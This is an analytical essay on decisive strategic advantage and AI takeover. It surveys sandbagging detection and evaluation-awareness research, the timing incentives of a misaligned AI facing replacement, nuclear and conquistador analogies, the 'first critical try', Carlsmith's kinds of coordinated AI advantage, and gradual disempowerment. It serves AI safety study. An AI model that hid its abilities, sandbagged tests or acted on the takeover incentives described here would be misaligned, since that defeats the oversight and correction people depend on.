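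*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognize evaluations, and provides a standard way to measure this. The benchmark contains transcripts of the safety tests that developers currently report for their leading models and transcripts of ordinary use. It measures how reliably each model can tell them apart and how easy each test is to recognize, so developers can see which tests most need replacing. However, a model that recognizes a test will not necessarily underperform in it, and may try harder, as students usually do in exams.

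*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, with a method psychologists use to check whether patients are faking an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows nothing will get about 25 right. A person who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because a guesser would score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always chooses the first option will get about 25 right if the correct answers are evenly spread, so its score can't be distinguished from that of a model that doesn't know the answers.

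Another way to detect sandbagging is to add small random changes to a model's weights. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* mentions earlier research in which this improved the scores of sandbagging models, which would be unexpected if a model were already doing its best. This method requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators may not have, so the paper develops one that uses only the model's behavior.

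*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tests methods for detecting sandbagging. One team prepares five models, training some to underperform on certain tests and the rest as decoys that keep their full ability but are meant to confuse investigators. A second team then tries to identify which models are sandbagging and on which tests. Because the first team knows the answer, the exercise can measure how often a method fails, which would be impossible with a model whose honesty was unknown. The paper suggests that current models are unlikely to sandbag undetected under basic monitoring, but that such monitoring is fragile.

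People can also judge what an AI can do from evidence other than test scores. If customers use a model all day to write software, it cannot easily hide how well it programs unless it also does that work badly. People don't need the model's cooperation to count the computers it runs on or examine the security of the systems it would have to defeat. An ability is much easier to hide if it has no use in ordinary work, and this may be true of several abilities that a takeover would require.

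### When the holder is unsure

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might not know that it has one, because it cannot rehearse a takeover, its opponents keep secrets from it, and an apparent opportunity might be a test.

States can misjudge their position in the same way. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz imagines the United States racing to build an AI that would give it a DSA, unaware that no such AI is achievable. It might gain enough of a lead to win a war with heavy losses, but not enough to impose its values on the world. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have responded violently to every attempt at contact. Even with far better technology, no one has been able to impose their will on the islanders without doing morally unacceptable harm. An AI might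 not care about that harm, and Mateusz accepts that an AI could be capable of taking over the world even if it could not reliably deliver victory to one country.

An AI that overestimates its strength may try to take control too early and fail. The failure would warn people that similar systems are willing to try, but only if they recognized it as an attempt to take control, and a small attempt might be mistaken for a software fault or an ordinary cyberattack. An AI that underestimates its strength, or wants to be surer of winning, will wait. Observers would then see nothing unusual, just as they would if the AI were harmless or too weak to act.

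An AI that waits for a better chance of success risks being replaced first. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success today and would have an 80% chance in a year, but there is a 50% chance that its developer will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 40% chance, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 70%, waiting gives it only a 24% chance, and it does better to try now. pimpale similarly argues that an actor almost sure of winning has a strong incentive to take the "first viable DSA", because competitors might catch up. Developers who replace their models often may therefore provoke earlier attempts, which are more likely to fail and serve as a warning, though the early attempt in this example would still have a 30% chance of success.

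Failed attempts to seize power could also make later observation less reliable. If developers remove every AI that tries before it can succeed, those that remain will tend to be either harmless or patient, and a long period without incidents would not show which.

### Ruling out a decisive advantage

Because of these difficulties, no one can be certain whether an actor could take over, and some of them make it hard to rule out a DSA. But none of them prevents people from estimating the chance that an actor could take over.

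| Difficulty | Certainty in advance | Estimating in advance | Ruling a DSA out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only success seems to prove it | Unattainable | Possible from structure and partial tests | Not affected |
| Nobody can rehearse the attack | Unattainable, even for the attacker | Possible, but imprecise | Slightly harder, though defenders can test their own systems |
| Rivals change and keep secrets | Unattainable | Possible, but soon out of date | Possible only for a limited time |
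| The AI hides its abilities | Unattainable | Estimates are likely to be too low | Much harder for a capable system |
| The holder is unsure | Unattainable for the holder | Possible, but its behavior is a poor guide | A lack of attempts is not enough |

Detecting a decisive strategic advantage requires finding one route to power on which every step would probably succeed, while ruling one out requires showing that every possible route contains at least one step that would probably fail.

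It is easy to show that a weak system lacks a decisive advantage. A chess program that can only choose chess moves would fail on every route to takeover, including those nobody has imagined, and people can see this without knowing anything about the world's armies. For a more capable system, evaluators could look for a step that every route requires. For example, any takeover might require the AI to carry out a complicated plan for weeks without its developer noticing. If so, an AI with at most a 1% chance of doing that has at most a 1% chance of taking over, however good it is at everything else.

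Suppose that evaluators give an AI 300 independent attempts at a step that a takeover would require, and it fails every time. If its real success rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the AI cannot do it. But if there is also a 5% chance that the AI is failing on purpose, the evaluators would have to allow for a chance of a successful takeover as high as about 6%. Ten thousand more failures would not reduce that 5%, because an AI that was failing on purpose would produce them too.

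This AI falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if p, the chance of success that counts as a DSA, is set at 50%. But if p is set at 1%, the evaluators cannot rule a DSA out, even though they have a usable estimate. A developer that looks for a way its model could take over and finds none is in an even weaker position, because it may have missed one, or the model may have hidden the ability it would need.

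## Historical cases: could the holder of an advantage tell?

Writers on decisive strategic advantage (DSA) often use two historical examples, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Both left some record of what people at the time believed about the balance of power, so readers can compare those beliefs with what happened. The examples are not a fair sample, because writers chose them for their resemblance to decisive advantages.

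### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly in his fifth chapter, where he asks whether an actor with a DSA would use it to form a singleton. He writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, until the Soviet test of 1949 and for some time afterwards. In theory, it could have built as many bombs as possible and then threatened a first strike on the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. It could also have used its bombs as leverage to negotiate a strong world government.

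People proposed versions of both at the time. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for pressing the Soviet Union to accept an international authority, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give in. That year the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its monopoly and an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would lose their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

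Russell's proposal depended on Soviet leaders believing they would lose a war, and it is not obvious that they would have lost. In the discussion under Katja Grace's post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This participant added that the Soviets had a good air force to shoot down the bombers and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

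### The size of the stockpile

In 1949, only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, some senior officers and a few others knew how many nuclear bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained about this in a speech that year, asking whether the country possessed "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of the speech.

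The Department of Energy later published the numbers in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, gives higher numbers in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
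| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The NRDC's figures are for the end of each year, and the Department's fact sheet does not give the time of year for its figures, which may explain part of the difference. On either count, the United States had very few bombs for the first half of its monopoly, and most of the stockpile's growth came in the last two years.

Secrecy also separated the people whose knowledge was needed to compare the two sides. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which estimated how a Soviet offensive would go, complained that nobody had told it the timing, scale or likely effectiveness of American atomic attacks, so it found it impossible to assess their effect on the Soviet Union.

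### The Harmon report

In October 1948, the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what their planned atomic offensive would achieve. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Harmon's report was the first systematic attempt to estimate how far an atomic attack would decide a war with the Soviet Union. It is dated 12 May 1949, nearly four years into the American atomic monopoly and less than four months before that monopoly ended.

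The war plan, TROJAN, began with attacks on 70 target areas over about 30 days. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected these to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. As many as 2.7 million people would die, and there would be another 4 million casualties. Fuel would soon run short, gradually weakening the army, navy and air force.

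But the attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union capitulate, or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population. For most Soviet citizens, the bombing would confirm what official propaganda had told them about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. This is plausible, since the Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the Second World War without surrendering. The bombing also would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

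The committee based these conclusions on the assumption that every bomb would reach its target, because its instructions excluded the chances of delivery. It also assumed, according to a less heavily censored copy of the report, that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The damage would have been smaller if Soviet fighters had shot down many of the bombers. The Joint Chiefs commissioned a separate study of delivery and planned to revise their conclusions when they had it. In January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, a team under Lieutenant General John Hull briefed President Truman on its evaluation of how the Air Force could carry out the offensive, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*.

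The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted Harmon's conclusions but thought psychological reactions were impossible to evaluate firmly. They called the findings on morale "informed opinions on an admittedly abstruse and controversial matter". The people with the best access to American secrets therefore had an estimate of the physical damage but could not say with confidence whether it would win the war.

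The report is good evidence that the planned offensive would not have given the United States control of the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence that the United States had no DSA. The committee examined one month of bombing, whereas Bostrom's scenario starts with an all-out effort to build more weapons and might require only preventing a Soviet bomb, not forcing a surrender. The committee also thought that early use of atomic weapons would have "transcending" advantages for American security, so both supporters and opponents of a first strike could have quoted its report.

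### When would the Soviet bomb come?

A state with a temporary advantage needs to know how long the advantage will last to judge how long it can safely wait. American intelligence badly misjudged how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was responsible for the government's best judgement on the question.

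The office's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became, in Steury's words, "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946, it expected the bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and was almost certain there would be none before 1951. By July 1948, it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA's director sent to Truman that month, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was even "remotely possible". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

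The analysts relied too much on the assumption that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. They knew from pre-war geological surveys that it had little high-grade ore, and they thought export controls would keep it from getting more. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains, of which the analysts had no direct evidence. A first strike intended to stop the Soviet programme would therefore probably have missed some of its uranium sources.

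They did have a strong clue that something was wrong. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and this amount was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The office recognized that the shipments pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to supply them. That conclusion relied on a doubtful estimate of Soviet reserves, and the shipments were good evidence that the estimate was wrong.

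Steury writes that the forecast last appeared on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, but the office seems to have repeated it afterwards. According to Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, a paper the office produced on 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The office was responsible for predicting the end of the monopoly but did not know it was over, although others in the government did. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the explosion on 3 September, and the CIA's director had told Truman on 9 September that an atomic explosion in Asia was the leading explanation for them (Burr, 2019).

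The director told Congress a few weeks later that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly right counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the forecast allowed. *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, a CIA memorandum from October 1949, makes the same comparison. Counting from mid-1953, the error was nearly four years, which is the relevant figure for a government deciding how long it could wait. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States had between 841 and 1,169 weapons in mid-1953, so a planner who trusted the forecast could have expected a much larger lead than the country ever had as the only nuclear power.

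After the test, the Americans made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet capability. In October 1949, the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If the United States ever had a decisive advantage, it may have kept that advantage after losing its monopoly, when American officials were more worried about their own vulnerability.

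The Soviet leaders were also poorly informed about what their opponents knew. They kept their test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to build weapons faster, and were probably stunned when Truman announced it. They had not known that the United States could detect the test.

### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 the Aztec capital had fallen. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such victories are precedents for a takeover by AI. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time.

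Kokotajlo was responding to a view he attributes to Grace and Paul Christiano, that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He thinks a modest lead in technology, combined with a strategic advantage such as experience or cunning, was enough for the conquistadors. They captured rulers and turned local factions against each other, so they never had to be stronger than everyone at once. He says he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that he had since read several history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

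One objection is that most of the fighting force was not Spanish. Kokotajlo has put native allies at 98% of Cortés's army. Many of them had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and could reasonably have thought that they were using Cortés for their own ends. A participant in the reading group remarked that the allies joined on the mistaken assumption that they would still be well placed afterwards. The Spaniards ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But it doesn't show that Spanish technology and cunning would have been decisive if the Aztecs had had fewer enemies.

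The objection about disease is harder to answer. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population before the final siege, and an epidemic may have set off the civil war that divided the Incas just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories and didn't help Europeans in Africa or Asia. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Afonso took ports rather than an empire of millions. Europeans with similar or better weapons also failed to conquer most of the African interior before the nineteenth century, as one would expect if disease had been very important in America.

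According to one reply to Kokotajlo's post, historians only began to take seriously the idea that disease was the main cause in the 1960s, more than four centuries after the conquests. If people with the whole historical record can't agree on why the conquests succeeded, people in 1519 were in a much worse position to judge the balance of power.

### What Cortés and Moctezuma could have known

When he landed, Cortés did not know how large the Aztec empire was or which of its neighbours would help him. The people of Tlaxcala, later his most important allies, fought him first. He could not have predicted the epidemic. His prospects also changed several times in two years. In late 1519, he was holding the emperor Moctezuma prisoner in the Aztec capital. The following summer, the city's inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. An observer that week would probably have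 expected Cortés to fail.

Moctezuma had better information than Cortés about some of this. He knew the size of his army and which of his subjects resented him, and he could find out how many Spaniards there were. He knew much less about horses, steel and guns, or about how many more ships might come. He had no more warning of smallpox than Cortés did.

What Moctezuma thought is hard to establish. In one familiar story, prophecies about returning gods left him unable to act, but the main witnesses were not neutral. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire*, a student paper, that Spanish letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. The story of an emperor paralysed by superstition fits that account well. He may instead have sensibly judged that a few hundred foreigners were more useful as guests than as enemies.

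Cortés may nevertheless have had a DSA in 1519. The Aztecs had resentful neighbours and no immunity to smallpox. If those conditions already made a Spanish victory likely, the advantage existed even though neither man could have recognized it. This case is more extreme than the American one, because American officials at least knew which weapon was supposed to be decisive.

Pizarro could judge his chances better than Cortés could, because he knew how Cortés had won. He too captured the emperor he faced, Atahualpa, early on, and Atahualpa seems to have had no idea that Cortés had done the same in Mexico. The second conquest partly copied the first, so the two are not independent evidence.

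Failed expeditions get much less attention than successful ones. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with horses, armour, steel weapons and about 300 men, more than Pizarro had in Peru. Four of the men survived. Anyone comparing only the men and equipment of the two expeditions in advance would have expected Narváez to do better.

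## Whether decisive advantage marks the point where mistakes cannot be corrected

Many people who worry about AI think that if a misaligned AI gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), humanity would be in the position of the Aztecs after 1521, who had no second chance and so could make little use of what they had learned about fighting Cortés. Spain, by contrast, survived Narváez's failure in Florida and could send other expeditions. If the comparison holds, the location of the threshold matters a great deal, because developers can fix mistakes made below it but might not be able to fix even one made above it.

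### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known statement of this argument is in his 2022 MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*. He says people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI so intelligent that it would kill everybody if misaligned. One example is an AI that can design molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. Another is an AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. These are abilities, but he chose them for what an AI could do with them in the world as it is, so his threshold is close to DSA.

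Yudkowsky thinks people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years if they could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed the world. He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems first, but worries that the lessons will not carry over to stronger ones.

Part of the reason is that developers train AI by letting a model act and adjusting it when the results are bad. They cannot adjust it after a result that kills them, so they have to train it to behave well under safe conditions and rely on that behavior to persist under dangerous ones.

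Some problems also appear only in more capable systems. An AI cannot deceive its programmers about its goals until it is clever enough to think of doing so. Yudkowsky reasons that, if we know nothing else, we should guess that about half of alignment problems first appear after deception does. This guess is very rough, and it does not account for how hard the problems are.

Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, managed to produce them, and found solutions that also worked outside the laboratory. He also doesn't think developers can avoid the test by keeping their own AI weak, because he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first actor gaining that ability.

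### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the two sides of the threshold "Before" and "After" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Before the threshold, an AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor capable enough to resist attempts to change its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

These definitions leave room for a stage between Before and After. An AI might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach, so that nobody could retrain it, and still be too weak to defeat humanity. People could still fight the AI, but Before would have ended because they could no longer correct it. After would begin only when the AI gained a DSA.

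*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares testing an AI to choosing a dictator. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would abuse absolute power, so you make him the mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that cannot take over has a reason to behave well that it would lose after gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

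Researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over. The supplement objects that an AI which falls for the trick is less intelligent than the kind it warns about, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on a theory that nobody had tested in those conditions. Newton's physics made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. The main warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

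Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which discusses failures in spaceflight and war. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander knew they could not repair it in person on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to improve how the lander managed its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. The lesson for AI is that a method of correcting mistakes can itself contain a mistake that people may not be able to correct.

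Commenters under the essay pointed out that having only one attempt does not make failure likely. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. An AI trying to take over might also have only one chance. Having only one attempt makes failure worse and deprives people of practice, but the odds depend on how well they understand the problem. Yudkowsky argues that the odds are bad because researchers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

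The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability. Collier's critical review of the book called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) disagrees, and seems right on this point. If AI improved by 1% a week, there would still be a first week in which it could take over. Slower progress would give researchers more time and let them learn from systems more like the first one that could take over, but they would still have to apply what they learned to an AI with an option that no earlier one had.

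### Learning one generation at a time

Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that experiments before the critical try teach people nothing about alignment. Paul Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often equivocates between this claim and the much weaker one that people have only one critical try. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question is whether people will learn enough. One compares it to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay the rent. Pointing out that pictures bring in money doesn't answer that question.

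In the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an alignment researcher argues that people could learn enough from earlier AIs, because there will be a long series of AI "Bobs". The early ones do short programming tasks, later ones do the work of an intern and then a manager, and eventually one might be the mayor of a town. To surprise everyone at the end, the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects to see increasingly large failures instead. If disaster came anyway, people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

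This is a good reason to doubt that a dangerous AI will appear without any warning. It is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well only because it expects to lose, since it would no longer expect to lose once it gained a DSA. Another participant replies that developers can improve their monitoring after every failure, but the final test comes when an AI really can take over, and developers cannot repeat it. Others say that AI systems already fail visibly, and that developers patch each failure without solving the underlying problem. If so, more warnings would not help much.

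*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that alignment methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, not all the way from weak systems to superintelligence. For example, developers need methods that carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the methods used on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, do not need to work on GPT-5.4.

This argument depends heavily on where the threshold lies. To take invented numbers, suppose there are 20 more generations of AI, and the developer's methods have a 99% chance of still working on each one. A failure before the threshold is recoverable, so only the generations beyond it count. The chance of getting through all of those without a failure is about 95% if the last five generations have a DSA, and about 86% if the last fifteen do.

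These figures hold only if every step between generations is equally difficult, which Yudkowsky denies. If the step that first gives an AI the option of taking over has a 70% chance of going well, and the other four still have 99%, the chance that all five go well falls to 67%. A small increase in an AI's ability can cause a large change in its behavior, because its incentives can change a great deal when its chance of winning goes from 45% to 55%.

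One participant in the *non-review* discussion compares crossing this threshold to shipping a machine from America to Australia. The machine usually still works, because most of the differences in conditions don't affect it. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of AI. All the evidence so far comes from AIs that could not take over.

### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tied the first critical try to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do, whereas before it was enough that the AIs could not succeed in taking over.

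Carlsmith finds parts of the usual argument less alarming than they sound. A person who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from being fatally poisoned, so each new bottle is a critical try, but this is no cause for concern because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions with less at stake. And AIs may turn out not to develop plans to seize power, in which case developers could succeed without solving any difficult problem. The developers would still have taken a serious risk if they did not know this beforehand.

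His main contribution is to separate four ways in which AIs could be in a position to disempower humanity.

| Kind of DSA | Example | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could defeat everyone who opposed it, without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | The AIs that run an army, defend its networks and monitor other AIs could agree to seize power together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
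| Short-term correlation | AIs that had never communicated would overwhelm people if they all sought power during the same war | Harder still, because preventing communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | AIs that escaped months apart, in different countries, would together leave people with no power | Easier than short-term correlation, because people have time to deal with each escape |

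Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they have a common origin and want the same outcome for the world as a whole. A million such copies could therefore have a unilateral decisive strategic advantage. Two AIs from different companies are separate agents even if their goals match. Two copies of one model are also separate agents if each cares mainly about its own survival.

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a decisive strategic advantage. They could spread advanced AI widely and keep improving their defences, so that anyone who tried to take over would face strong opposition. This would be difficult if one AI could improve or copy itself very quickly.

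Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI whose work nobody understands might take another such AI. These AIs might then be able to take over together, even though none could do so alone. Carlsmith thinks it likely that some group of AIs will eventually have a coordination DSA if development continues unabated. People could delay this by relying more on defences that are not AI agents, or by denying AIs any private means of communication, though he doubts that the second measure would work for long against very intelligent systems.

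Yudkowsky and Soares are more dismissive of plans for superintelligences to police each other. They argue in the book's supplement that people would have only one chance to find out whether such a plan worked. They also see no way to make any of the AIs care about people, so the AIs would have little reason to protect people.

Correlation is dangerous because people have a limited capacity to respond. Suppose governments need two months to contain an escaped AI and can deal with three at a time. They could handle twelve escapes spread evenly over two years, because only one would be in progress at any moment. If all twelve happened in the same month, nine AIs would be free to gather money and computers while governments worked on the first three. In this example, the AIs would have a short-term correlation DSA but not a long-term one.

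Unconnected AIs might well act at the same time. A war or natural disaster could improve all their chances of success at once. If one AI openly tried to seize power, others might join in the hope of a share, or because they expected people to tighten security afterwards. The optimistic researcher in the *non-review* discussion accepts part of this, saying that once AI models are deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could do unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at the same moment.

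Carlsmith admits that he is stretching the term, since AIs that do not cooperate have no common strategy. But his four kinds of advantage show that the critical try could be the decision to give a twelfth ordinary model control of something important when eleven others already have such control. That decision need not involve building an unusually capable model, and a test of the twelfth model alone would probably find nothing alarming.

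Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* still calls "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental difficulty. He concedes that the proposal in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) does not remove the challenge of succeeding on the first safety-critical try.

### Critical tries without a decisive advantage

A commenter on Carlsmith's analysis objected that the first critical try need not coincide with a DSA. Suppose people make misaligned AIs essential to the world economy and realize only five years later that they can no longer remove them. The critical mistake was making the AIs essential, even though no AI could have won a fight at the time. Violent takeover is only one way to lose control, and protecting against it might leave others open. The commenter gave the example of payday loans and casinos, which clever people use to take money from others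 without force and often legally.

Another commenter proposed that a try is critical if it starts a process that people are unlikely to stop, even if it goes badly. They might be unable to stop it, or able but unwilling, and DSA covers only the first case. For example, a government might have the power to switch off a set of AIs but refuse because hospitals, banks and farms all depended on them and millions would suffer.

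### The point of no return

DSA may also come too late to serve as a deadline for prevention. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) argues that people trying to reduce AI risk should care less about when an AI takes over than about when they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk. He calls this the point of no return and thinks it could come years before the takeover.

In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI and keeps it contained because nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is not enough time to convince them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AIs make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but its persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments and AI companies will not take the risk seriously.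 The AIs in the second and third examples do not need to be close to a decisive strategic advantage.

One critic replied that a point of no return only makes sense relative to people's means of intervening. Suppose you want to stop a falling ball with a net that breaks if the ball is moving faster than 49 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, you have five seconds after the ball is dropped. With a net that can withstand twice that speed, you have ten. You can't work out when it is too late from the ball alone. The critic also doubted that influence over the future disappears at one identifiable moment. On a pessimistic view, people lost some of it in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside all his other work to focus on alignment.

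Kokotajlo agreed that the point where mistakes can no longer be corrected depends on who is trying to intervene. He said he had meant this from the beginning, because he had defined that point by what a particular group could still do with its current influence. He also acknowledged that the group might gradually lose its ability to intervene.

The point of no return depends on who is intervening, which explains much of the gap between it and DSA. A few dozen researchers may lose their last chance to change a government's policy while the government could still shut down every data centre in the country. A DSA is closer to the point where even a united humanity would probably fail. It is therefore a sensible limit for emergency measures, but anyone whose plan takes ten years to work needs an earlier deadline.

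### Catastrophe without domination

An AI can also do terrible harm without being able to rule afterwards. Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, points out that an AI might destroy human civilization and be destroyed in the process. Such an AI would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so he proposes a lower threshold, "major strategic advantage". An AI reaches it when its technology and other strengths are enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being around the world, with at least 10 million deaths.

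Major strategic advantage is a better threshold than DSA for people who want to prevent mass death, but it does not mark the point where mistakes become irreversible. The Second World War killed several times as many people as Sotala's definition requires, and the survivors rebuilt their countries. After an AI disaster on this scale, people might be able to shut down similar systems and learn from what happened. For irreversible harm, the ability to cause extinction matters as much as the ability to dominate, because an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, even if it never had a DSA.

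### Gradual loss of control

In Sotala's scenario, an AI still attacks. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their future without an attack, a process the researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to serve human interests. If AI does more of the work, that reason weakens, even if each decision to replace a person with an AI seems sensible at the time.

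A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and content. If nearly all of its revenue came from a few AI companies instead, it would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Many governments that depend on oil revenue are not very accountable, which gives this idea some support. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome is not inevitable.

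The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of trust in institutions, gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

Neither process needs an actor that could take over if it tried. Carlsmith's long-term correlation DSA resembles gradual disempowerment, but it requires AIs that choose to seek power in harmful ways. Gradual disempowerment could happen even with AIs that do exactly what their owners ask, so a threshold set at DSA would give no warning of it.

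It is less clear when a gradual loss becomes irreversible. People who notice that their government has stopped responding to them can still vote, strike or protest for a while, and a slow decline gives them more opportunities to do so than a sudden attack. But strikes are useless if nobody needs the strikers' work, so these means of correction may weaken as the decline continues. No society has yet handed most of its work to AI, so the argument rests on comparisons with more limited changes.

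### An unknown threshold

Carlsmith notes that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. Suppose they think an AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage within the next ten generations, and that each generation has a 10% chance of being the first to do so. A developer who says the next model is still safe to learn from is probably right, but the 10% chance of being wrong is very high if a misaligned model would kill everyone.

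Somebody who says that a particular model is the critical one faces the opposite problem, because the claim has only a 10% chance of being right for any model in the series. The chance that the threshold has already been crossed, however, rises with each generation and reaches 50% by the fifth. Campaigners who call every new model the critical one will be wrong at least nine times out of ten, and people may stop listening to them.

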